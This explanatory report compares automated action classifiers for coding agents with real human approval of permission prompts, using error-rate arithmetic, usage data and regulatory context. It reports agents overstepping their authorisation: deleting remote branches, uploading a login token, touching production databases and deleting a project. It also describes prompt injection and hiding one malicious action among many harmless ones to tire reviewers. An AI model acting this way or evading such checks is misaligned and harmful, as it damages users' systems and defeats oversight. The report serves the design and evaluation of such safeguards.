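# Comparing automated action classifiers with the way people really approve AI agents' actions

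## What does an action classifier do, and how are its errors counted?

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run shell commands and reach the network. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. The user types a task, and the agent works on it in a loop, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

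The commands often run on the user's own machine, within reach of files and passwords, so a bad one can do real damage. Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are lines of development on a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal compute cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which alter a database's structure, against a production database. Anthropic calls such actions overeager because the agent goes beyond what the user authorised while trying to finish the task. The article also lists honest mistakes about how much a command will affect, prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in a file or web page for the agent to read), and a misaligned model pursuing its own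 goal, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

The simplest safeguard is the permission prompt, which stops the agent and asks the user to allow or deny one action. Under manual approval, the user answers every prompt. Users who tire of this can write standing allow rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. A rule for `npm test`, which runs the project's tests, is narrow, but a rule for any command that starts with `python` allows almost anything, since a Python script can do whatever the shell can.

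A sandbox instead uses the operating system to limit which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. The agent needs no permission to act within those limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. The drawback of a sandbox is that someone has to configure each new capability.

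In bypass mode, the agent acts with no prompts and no classifier. Claude Code's flag for this is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, though a few actions, such as deleting the user's whole home directory, still trigger a prompt by default. The Codex equivalent, full access, also removes the sandbox.

An action classifier, the newest of these choices, is a second model that checks an action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it before it runs.

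### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic released its classifier in March 2026 as a research preview, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between constant prompts and no permission checks at all. Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's allow, ask and deny rules, then lets through read-only actions and edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. The classifier checks the remaining actions: most shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside services, and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. It also checks writes to a few protected paths, such as Claude Code's own configuration, even when an allow rule covers them. When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, because they would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

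The classifier has two stages. In the first, the model reads the transcript with an instruction to err on the side of blocking, and answers with a single yes or no. If it finds nothing to block, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model gets the same input again, except that the final instruction now asks for careful reasoning, and this second verdict decides whether the action runs.

The second stage reviews only the actions that the filter flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch dangerous actions that the filter missed. It usually adds some misses by releasing dangerous actions that the filter had flagged. For example, if the filter flagged 95% of dangerous actions and the second stage upheld 90% of those flags (both figures are invented), the whole pipeline would catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, of dangerous actions. Anthropic also measured fewer false alarms and more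 misses when it added the second stage.

The model checks an action against a list of block rules, then a list of exceptions, and then considers what the user authorised. The March version had more than twenty block rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and pushing changes straight to a shared main branch. Anthropic has added many since. Judging what the user authorised is harder. In one case from the incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern that matched them and issued a delete. Anthropic wants the classifier to block this, because the user may have meant only the local copies. Likewise, the classifier is instructed to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

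In March the classifier's input consisted of the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the bare commands). Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent's claims, such as that the user had implicitly agreed earlier, cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It strips out tool results because they can contain hostile text. A separate probe scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like an attack. As a result of the stripping, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. When Anthropic tested other inputs, adding the agent's messages and the tool results worsened performance on its test set of overeager actions. Showing the tool calls alone produced the fewest misses of any variant, but the classifier then blocked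 actions the user had plainly asked for.

The classifier's input had grown by September 2026 to include the project's CLAUDE.md file, where users keep standing instructions for the agent, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The classifier also received a report on uncommitted work before any command that might destroy that work, and its model had changed from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Because of these changes, results from the March version apply to an older system with the same name.

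When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the job. The user can also retry the blocked action by hand. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. In an unattended run, nobody is there to answer them. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit; by September, it refused the action and let the agent continue.

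### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, came out in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a replacement for the user at the sandbox boundary. Auto-review doesn't expand the sandbox, and Codex still works freely inside it. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as reach a blocked website or edit a file outside the workspace, it asks for approval, and a separate agent answers the request.

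According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent's input typically includes the user's messages, the updates that the main agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their outputs. It excludes the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive the agent's visible prose or tool outputs. Including them gives OpenAI's reviewer more context to judge from, but also more text that an attacker or the agent itself could have shaped.

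The reviewer then grades the risk. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed where policy allows them, high-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user and no matching deny rule, and critical-risk actions never run. If the review crashes or times out, the action does not run. A denial includes a rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again and can still fail.

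Trębacz and colleagues illustrate how Auto-review works with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and were not reviewed. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer route in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3, so the user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model hiding its intentions might do harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

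According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. By December, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* listed auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally. OpenAI, by contrast, has kept the person as the default reviewer. According to OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide from September, users of the desktop app must first enable Auto-review in the settings, and the app does not then select it automatically.

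Other companies have since released variations. In October GitHub (2026) made "assisted permissions" generally available in Copilot, its coding assistant. A model lets clearly safe requests through and sends the rest to the user. Amazon's coding tool Kiro followed in November. Giri and Raina (2026) explain in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that its reviewing model approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it is unsure.

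### Counting the errors

Any check that allows or blocks actions can mistakenly allow a dangerous one or block a harmless one. The table gives invented counts for a classifier that reviewed 10,000 actions.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 50 | 9,930 | 9,980 |
| Total | 66 | 9,934 | 10,000 |

The catch rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the check blocks, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions that the check allows, here 4 of 20, or 20%. The false-block rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, here 50 of 9,980, or about 0.5%. The base rate is the share of all reviewed actions that are dangerous, here 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%.

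A catch rate means little without a false-block rate. A check that blocks everything catches every dangerous action but makes the agent useless, while one that allows everything has a false-block rate of zero but catches nothing. Real classifiers fall somewhere between, and their designers can usually make them more or less cautious. A more cautious version of the invented classifier might catch 19 of the 20 dangerous actions but block 800 harmless ones, which is three more catches and 750 more false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what happens after a false alarm. In auto mode, the agent often just retries once. Where each alarm interrupts a person, false alarms can make the agent less safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that frustrated users switch to full access or write sweeping allow rules, after which those commands aren't checked at all.

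The base rate matters because when harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones, even a low false-block rate can make most blocks false. In the table, only 16 of the 66 blocks, about 24%, stopped something dangerous. If dangerous actions were ten times rarer and both error rates stayed the same, that share would fall to about 3%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when dangerous actions are rare. Someone who approved all 10,000 actions without reading them would be right 99.8% of the time.

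An error rate also depends on which actions are counted in the denominator. If all seven denials in OpenAI's illustration were mistakes, they would be 1% of the actions the reviewer saw and 0.07% of the actions the agent took. A false-block rate for Auto-review, which judges only requests to leave a sandbox, is therefore hard to compare with one for auto mode, whose classifier judges most shell commands. Copilot is hard to compare for a different reason. When its model flags an action, a person is prompted to decide whether it goes ahead. If the model flagged 95% of dangerous actions and users refused half of those, the system as a whole would stop 47.5%.

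Finally, the people who label a test set must decide which actions belong in the "dangerous" row. They can't tell from the command's text alone, because they have to judge whether the user consented to the action as well as how much damage it does. For example, overwriting a shared branch's history is routine if the user asked for exactly that, but overeager if the user asked only for a tidy-up.

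### Compared with what?

In its March article, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real overeager actions, and wrote that whether this is acceptable "depends on what you're comparing against". Judging the catch rate therefore requires a baseline, which is what would have happened to the same actions without the classifier. There are three possible baselines.

Without any check, as in bypass mode, nearly every dangerous action the agent proposed would run. In careful review, a person reads and understands each request and stays alert to danger. In habitual approval, a person answers every prompt out of routine, reading little or nothing.

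## Which baseline should a catch rate be judged against?

The right baseline for a classifier depends on the decision. For most users, and for a company choosing a default, it is probably the way people really answer permission prompts. An operator who actually gets careful review should compare the classifier with that review. The argument is mostly arithmetic, but part of it concerns what reviewers owe to the people their approvals affect.

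### The arithmetic of a switch

Suppose a classifier, A, replaces some other check, B, for N actions, and a share p of those actions (the base rate) is dangerous. Let H be the harm from one dangerous action that gets through and K the cost of one false block, both in the same unit, such as money or hours of work. Then:

net benefit = N · p · (catch rate of A − catch rate of B) · H − N · (1 − p) · (false-block rate of A − false-block rate of B) · K

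N · p is the number of dangerous actions, so the part before the minus sign is the extra harm A prevents compared with B. The part after it is the loss from A's additional false blocks. B can be a person, another classifier or no check at all. If there is no check, both of B's rates are zero.

Suppose 100,000 actions would each raise a permission prompt under manual approval, and 100 of them are dangerous. The classifier catches 83 of the dangerous actions and misses 17, and each miss does one unit of harm.

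| What the classifier replaces | Dangerous actions caught before | Effect of switching to the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 83 harms prevented |
| Habitual approval | 14 | 69 harms prevented |
| Careful review | 95 | 12 harms added |
| An assumed mix of users | 18.6 | 64.4 harms prevented |

Anthropic reported the 17% miss rate in March, and the 14% figure is close to the share that paid testers caught in its August study. The careful reviewer's 95% and the base rate are guesses.

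The mix assumes that 25% of the actions come from users in bypass mode, 65% from habitual approvers and 10% from careful reviewers. Out of 100 dangerous actions, these users together catch 0.65 × 14 + 0.10 × 95, or 18.6. Switching to the classifier raises the average catch rate a lot, but careful reviewers do worse. For the 10 dangerous actions they face, expected misses rise from 0.5 to 1.7. If everyone were either careful or habitual, the switch would do more harm than good overall only if careful reviewers handled more than about 85% of the actions.

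The classifier also blocks harmless actions. At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic reported for the March version, it would block about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If a habitual approver blocks none, switching to the classifier is worthwhile as long as one prevented harm outweighs about six false blocks (400 ÷ 69). That condition is easy to meet when a false block leads to one retry and a miss can destroy a production database, but harder to meet if most of the "dangerous" actions would have done trivial damage.

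The classifier does worse than the careful reviewer on harm and probably on false blocks too, but it saves time, which the formula leaves out. At an assumed 20 seconds each, a reviewer would take about 556 hours to read 100,000 requests. The reviewer would allow 12 fewer harms than the classifier, which works out to about 46 hours of reading per harm prevented. That much reading is worthwhile to prevent a leak of customer records, but unreasonable to prevent the loss of a scratch file.

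The formula also holds N fixed, but N may well grow. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though some of that difference may come from which customers adopt it. If the number of actions also rose by 25%, the classifier's misses would go from 17 to about 21. That is still far fewer than the 86 a habitual approver lets through at the old volume, but the classifier would miss about 16 more than the careful reviewer does at that volume, up from 12 more.

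### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

A user picking a mode needs only their own catch rate as a baseline, but few people know theirs. Software practitioners who took part in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Someone who reads closely for the first ten minutes could sincerely believe they are a careful reviewer, even if they read less closely later. A user who can't say what the last five commands they approved did should probably use the habitual row of the table.

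A company setting a default has to average over its users. It should weight them by actions, because heavier users contribute more dangerous actions, and count only the people whom the default moves. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, users who had already set a different starting mode could keep it, including those who had chosen bypass mode. Most of the gain from replacing no check at all therefore shouldn't be credited to the default. Without the bypass users, the assumed mix catches about 25% of dangerous actions, and the classifier prevents about 58 harms per hundred dangerous actions instead of 64. A few of those users could reasonably be counted, since some people get frustrated with prompts and later leave manual approval.

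Anthropic changed its own baseline between March and August 2026. In March, it called auto mode a substantial improvement for people in bypass mode and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approved every action by hand. It intended auto mode for bypass users and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the overhead. By August, Anthropic was testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". It no longer compared auto mode with careful approval, though the August article still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

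The change of baseline is defensible. In March people had to turn auto mode on, and many were presumably choosing between it and bypass mode. A default reaches people who never choose a mode, and for them the average user is the right comparison. The average user is also a far easier baseline to beat, and the company that chose it sells the product and advertises the extra output. The March concession still stands after the August result, because a classifier can beat the average user by a wide margin and still be worse than a careful user, as in the table.

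It is less clear which baseline OpenAI uses. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review catches many of the actions "humans would want stopped", which is probably a stricter test than what people actually stop when prompted. For false blocks, however, they used requests that users had approved as the reference, and reported that Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. If some of those users were approving out of habit, some of the other 0.9% may have been dangerous actions that Auto-review was right to refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises a similar concern about tools that learn permissions from past decisions, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

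### Critical systems

The operator of a payment system or a power grid can often arrange for careful review. Perhaps only a few hundred agent actions a month touch its live systems, so it can give each one ten minutes and a second reader. With H so large and N so small, the operator has little reason to settle for less, and a classifier that misses 17% would be worse than careful review.

A careful user knows what they meant by a request. In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a branch's history. The person who typed the request would have known they hadn't meant that, but would have caught the mistake only if they were reading the approval prompt.

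An operator can also use different checks for different actions. Anthropic advises against replacing review with auto mode for sensitive operations, and Claude Code's ask rules force a prompt for named commands even in auto mode. An organisation can also disable auto mode entirely. With ask rules on deployments alone, an engineer might see five prompts a day instead of two hundred, and have time to read them.

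The operator does have to check that its reviewers are reviewing carefully. If they are just clicking through, the 95% figure doesn't describe what they actually catch. Planted tests, which slip harmless but dangerous-looking items into the reviewers' normal stream, can reveal this.

### The human catch rate falls as requests pile up

Careful and habitual approvers are often the same person at different times of day, which makes a single human catch rate misleading. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability r depends on ℓ, the number of requests so far:

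r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. Up to C requests, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further request lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability reaches that floor at the 65th request.

If dangerous actions are spread evenly through a session, this reviewer catches an average of 100% of them in a session of 25 requests, about 87% in one of 50, 56% in one of 100 and 27% in one of 500. The reviewer outperforms a classifier that catches 83% only in sessions of up to about 55 requests.

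Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. A separate model scored each action for risk, the riskier ones went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran unreviewed. Sending more actions to the reviewer helped only up to a point. After that, the extra requests used up attention needed for dangerous actions.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
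|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, not a human study. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from the assumption that attention runs down, and the next step would be to fit the curve to real reviewers. The absolute figures are high partly because the risk-scoring model did badly on these cases. The simulated reviewer, however, is better than a real one because it starts out perfect. Testers in Anthropic's August study blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, which fits the direction of the curve, but even early in a session they blocked far less than 100% of them.

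An attacker can also exploit the decline. In Turan's simulation, one malicious action hidden behind 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time when the reviewer had to check 88% of routine actions. When the reviewer saw 26% of them, the attack failed until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. A human catch rate therefore means little without the number of requests the person had already answered.

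### Is an inattentive person a fair comparison?

The comparison with habitual approval is meant only to show whether switching to a classifier reduces harm. A classifier that does better than someone who isn't paying attention may still not be safe enough. Whether the remaining 17 harms are tolerable depends on how bad they are, whichever baseline is used. If 17 is too many, approving by hand is worse, because the same users would let through 86, and the sensible response is to restrict what the agent can do.

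A harder complaint to answer is that the standard should reflect what reviewers should do, not what they actually do. The best support for it comes from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, in which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, whom companies urge to review and double-check while giving them almost no means to do it well. If they are right, the vendor is partly responsible for the low human catch rate, and it gets credit when its classifier beats users whom its own prompts have tired out.

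Mitchell and colleagues prefer to support the reviewer. Among other things, they propose that users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that agents present a finished piece of work as one batch of changes for review. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and assign approvals to people who don't benefit from them.

These proposals may well raise the human catch rate, but Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and didn't measure by how much. Several of the proposals also need an organisation behind them, since a developer working alone has nobody to share reviews with. A duty to read closely is also a poor standard if nobody could keep it up through two hundred prompts a day. Still, a vendor that hasn't tried the easy improvements has little basis for calling its users' inattention unavoidable. The proposals also include automated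 checks for properties that require no human judgement, and limits that reserve the reviewer's attention for decisions that do. Copilot's assisted permissions, which pass doubtful requests to the user, are closer to this approach than auto mode is.

A comparison within one session would also miss a problem that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983 and called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practice and awareness its operator has when something goes wrong. Auto mode resumes prompting after three blocks in a row, which is an unusual moment, and the user may not have read a request all day. Catch rates from people who are used to manual approval could overstate how well that user will do.

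An employer or a court can also hold a person responsible for an approval, but not a classifier. Responsibility takes more than a name on an approval, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A manager who has the title but neither understands the system nor can change it fails this condition, and so, presumably, does a developer who approves `python3 setup.py` without looking inside the script. *Humanwashing* (2026) warns that talk of a "human in the loop" can let organisations avoid accountability.

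Under auto mode, responsibility moves to whoever supplied the classifier, wrote its rules and chose to rely on it. Those people can meet the tracing condition only if they know the classifier's error rates, which is a reason to publish them. The objection still holds where a law or contract requires a named person to authorise a particular act, such as releasing a payment, because a better catch rate doesn't satisfy that requirement.

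Instead of using a classifier, a company could also fix the prompts, tighten the sandbox or ask for approval less often. The prompts could be improved. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 of those 105, the user had let actions through automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action.

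A sandbox reduces the number of requests a person has to review. In OpenAI's illustration, only 7.2% of actions needed to leave the sandbox. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who had to approve all 500 actions in a session would catch 27% of the dangerous ones, but one who saw only the 36 that needed to leave the sandbox would catch about 96% of the dangerous ones among them. The curve is assumed and the calculation ignores any harm inside the sandbox, so the exact figures don't matter much. But a company that has compared its classifier only with a person facing every request hasn't established that the classifier is the best remedy. The comparison should also include manual approval combined with a sandbox in which commands run without prompts, which Claude Code already offers, and auto mode inside a sandbox, since Anthropic says the two work together.

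### The same choice in driverless cars

Developers of driverless cars had to decide whether to compare them with average drivers or attentive ones. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with both.

Waymo's comparison with average drivers covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (0.67 per million miles against 3.77). To build the benchmark, researchers started with police-reported crashes in the same areas, kept only those involving passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, and gave more weight to the districts where it drives most. For the any-injury comparison, they also corrected for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

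An average driver is sometimes drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone, so a car could beat the average and still crash where an attentive person wouldn't. Waymo therefore also uses a model driver called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", which never gets distracted or tired. Waymo (2022) says this level of performance doesn't exist in the human population. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested both in simulations based on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Each took the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. Waymo's system prevented collisions in 12 of 16 conflicts and cut the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and cut the risk by 84%.

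Waymo's lead over an attentive driver is therefore two collisions in 16, which is much less striking than its record against average drivers. However, the simulations test only the response to an emergency, not driving as a whole. Waymo (2026) introduced another model, ReD, in June to represent a careful and competent driver. NIEON models when a person would react, while ReD also models how a good driver anticipates trouble and chooses between braking and swerving.

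There is much less evidence on permission prompts. The average-driver benchmark is based on police records, but there is no equivalent record of developers approving bad commands. A careful approver is also harder to define than a careful driver, because people agree on what a collision is but not on which agent actions are too risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 test actions as three different reviewers. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one.

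### What a regulator can require

A regulator has good reason to use both baselines, as Waymo does. Comparing a classifier with ordinary users indicates whether it would leave people worse off than they are now, and the careful-review baseline keeps ordinary carelessness from becoming the official standard. A rule based only on careful review could backfire, because a classifier that fell short would stay off the market while people went on clicking through prompts.

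Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, uses a careful reviewer as its standard. As *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) summarises it, overseers should be able to understand what a system can and can't do and interpret its outputs correctly. They should also stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much, and override it when necessary.

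These duties don't apply yet because an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the deadlines. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The summary doesn't list ordinary coding work among those fields, so for most coding agents Article 14 is more a guide to what lawmakers expect from an overseer than a binding rule.

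How regulators test for compliance with human oversight requirements will matter as much as the requirements' wording. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* describes a checklist approach, covering items such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, has heard about the tendency to overtrust AI and has a stop button. Someone who approves actions out of habit could satisfy all of these. The other approach is to have overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they detect and override its faulty outputs, which comes close to measuring their catch rate.

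## How do people answer permission prompts in everyday use?

Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic put the share at 93% in a March 2026 article and 97% in an August one. The drop in refusals from 7% to 3% may not be due to users becoming less careful. Auto mode came out in March, so some of the people most tired of prompts had probably switched to it by August, and the models that propose the commands had also changed. Neither article gives the number of prompts behind its figure.

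Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, a much higher rate than for permission prompts. Anthropic treats the gap as a sign that people scrutinise plans but approve permission prompts with little attention. That may be right, but it depends on which prompts people still see and how well approval rates measure attention.

### Actions that never raise a prompt

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users as of June 2026 had written at least one rule by hand that lets shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic also reports that 5% have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python or Node, which is nearly as permissive. It doesn't specify whether these are shares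 of all users or only of those who wrote rules, so either about 24% of all users have a rule this broad or 48% do, which would be almost everyone who wrote one.

At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% is hard to interpret because it includes both people who once exempted a test command and people who always work in bypass mode. The 25% is more informative because those sessions contain almost no approvals unless the user changes mode.

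The 97% therefore covers only the actions that Claude Code still asks about. Suppose 1,000 commands would each raise a prompt for a user with no rules. If a quarter of them run in bypass sessions and allow rules cover half of the rest (an invented figure), users see 375 prompts and refuse about 11, which is about 1% of all the commands. Those 375 also aren't a random sample. Narrow rules remove routine commands from the prompts, so the remaining ones should be riskier and careful users should refuse more of them, but a rule that allows all Python commands removes dangerous ones too.

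Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among OpenAI's own staff. In internal traffic, a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One configuration file always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with its checks switched off. These people worked for the company that makes the agent, so they probably didn't do this only because they were unaware of the risks.

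People new to agents seem to start out less permissive. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 35 people from outside the software industry to set standing rules for an agent that would run their errands. The rules covered spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Payments and private messages may feel more serious than a Python script. But Yan's participants also chose their rules before a single short simulated day, whereas many Claude Code users have presumably written theirs after weeks of interruptions, so those users' broad allow rules may be largely a result of the prompts.

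### Approving less and interrupting more

People who stop approving each step may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop.

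Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A newcomer who approves actions one at a time rarely needs to interrupt, because they can say no at the next prompt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This explains both trends and is a good reason not to equate automatic approval with neglect.

Still, the interruptions don't seem to be much of a replacement safety check. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Smaller groups already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons listed, although some of the corrections may have had that effect. Interruptions can also come too late. A person who is watching can stop an agent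 that has been off track for ten minutes, but a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about this style of oversight. Its *How we contain Claude across products* calls the approach fallible because it relies on users being technical and attentive enough to notice the drift. Noticing it gets harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

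The trend with experience also has other possible explanations. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been different from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more human input. Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval probably comes from people finding the setting.

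*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent check on the interruption rate, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had opted into public logging. Claude Code users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, near the low end of Anthropic's range, and the rate stayed stable over the months of data. After a turn had finished, however, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure about 46% of the time. They did so about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code.

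These users are early adopters who chose to make their logs public, and they may be unusually diligent. But they object to nearly half of what an agent delivers, so they are clearly checking the results. That works well for code, which they can send back, but it is too late to prevent a password leak.

### What practitioners say, and what goes wrong

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports interviews with 18 practitioners, held between June and August, and a survey based on those interviews that received 115 responses. The questions about permissions were answered by 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer.

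| How respondents handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

These answers are self-reported and not fully consistent. In another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read the requests carefully. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views about permissions may be overrepresented. They suspect that more than a third have actually become less careful. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

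The last two rows of the table suggest that many practitioners fall somewhere between careful review and habitual approval. They approve what looks routine with little review and slow down for a deletion or a request for administrator rights. Someone who does this well would approve nearly everything and still catch a good share of dangerous actions. The method fails when a dangerous action looks ordinary, such as running a familiar-looking setup script that contains malicious code.

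Reports of actual damage include cases like that, but can't show how common such cases are. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* draws on 290 public reports about 13 agent products, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are GitHub issues, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack, and 83 a weakness with no demonstrated impact.

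User review played a part in 105 of the reports (36%), but this is not the rate at which reviewers fail. When someone reads a prompt and refuses a bad command, there is usually nothing to report. In 80 of the 105 cases, the user had let actions through automatically, so nobody was reading a prompt. The reports are therefore better evidence about bypass modes and standing approvals than about careless reading. For example, one Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

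### What an approval rate can show

Commentators often take the approval rate alone as proof that human review has failed. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, for instance, responds to the 93% figure by asking what happens when people stop pretending that the human in the loop works as designed. Anthropic argues more mildly that a rate as high as 97% suggests many users are clicking by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

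The arithmetic doesn't support either inference. If p is the base rate of dangerous actions among the requests, then:

approval rate = (1 − p) · (1 − false-block rate) + p · (1 − catch rate)

The catch rate appears only in the last term, where p multiplies it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, catching every dangerous action instead of none lowers the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points, so a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests. Nearly all other variation in the approval rate comes from the false-block rate.

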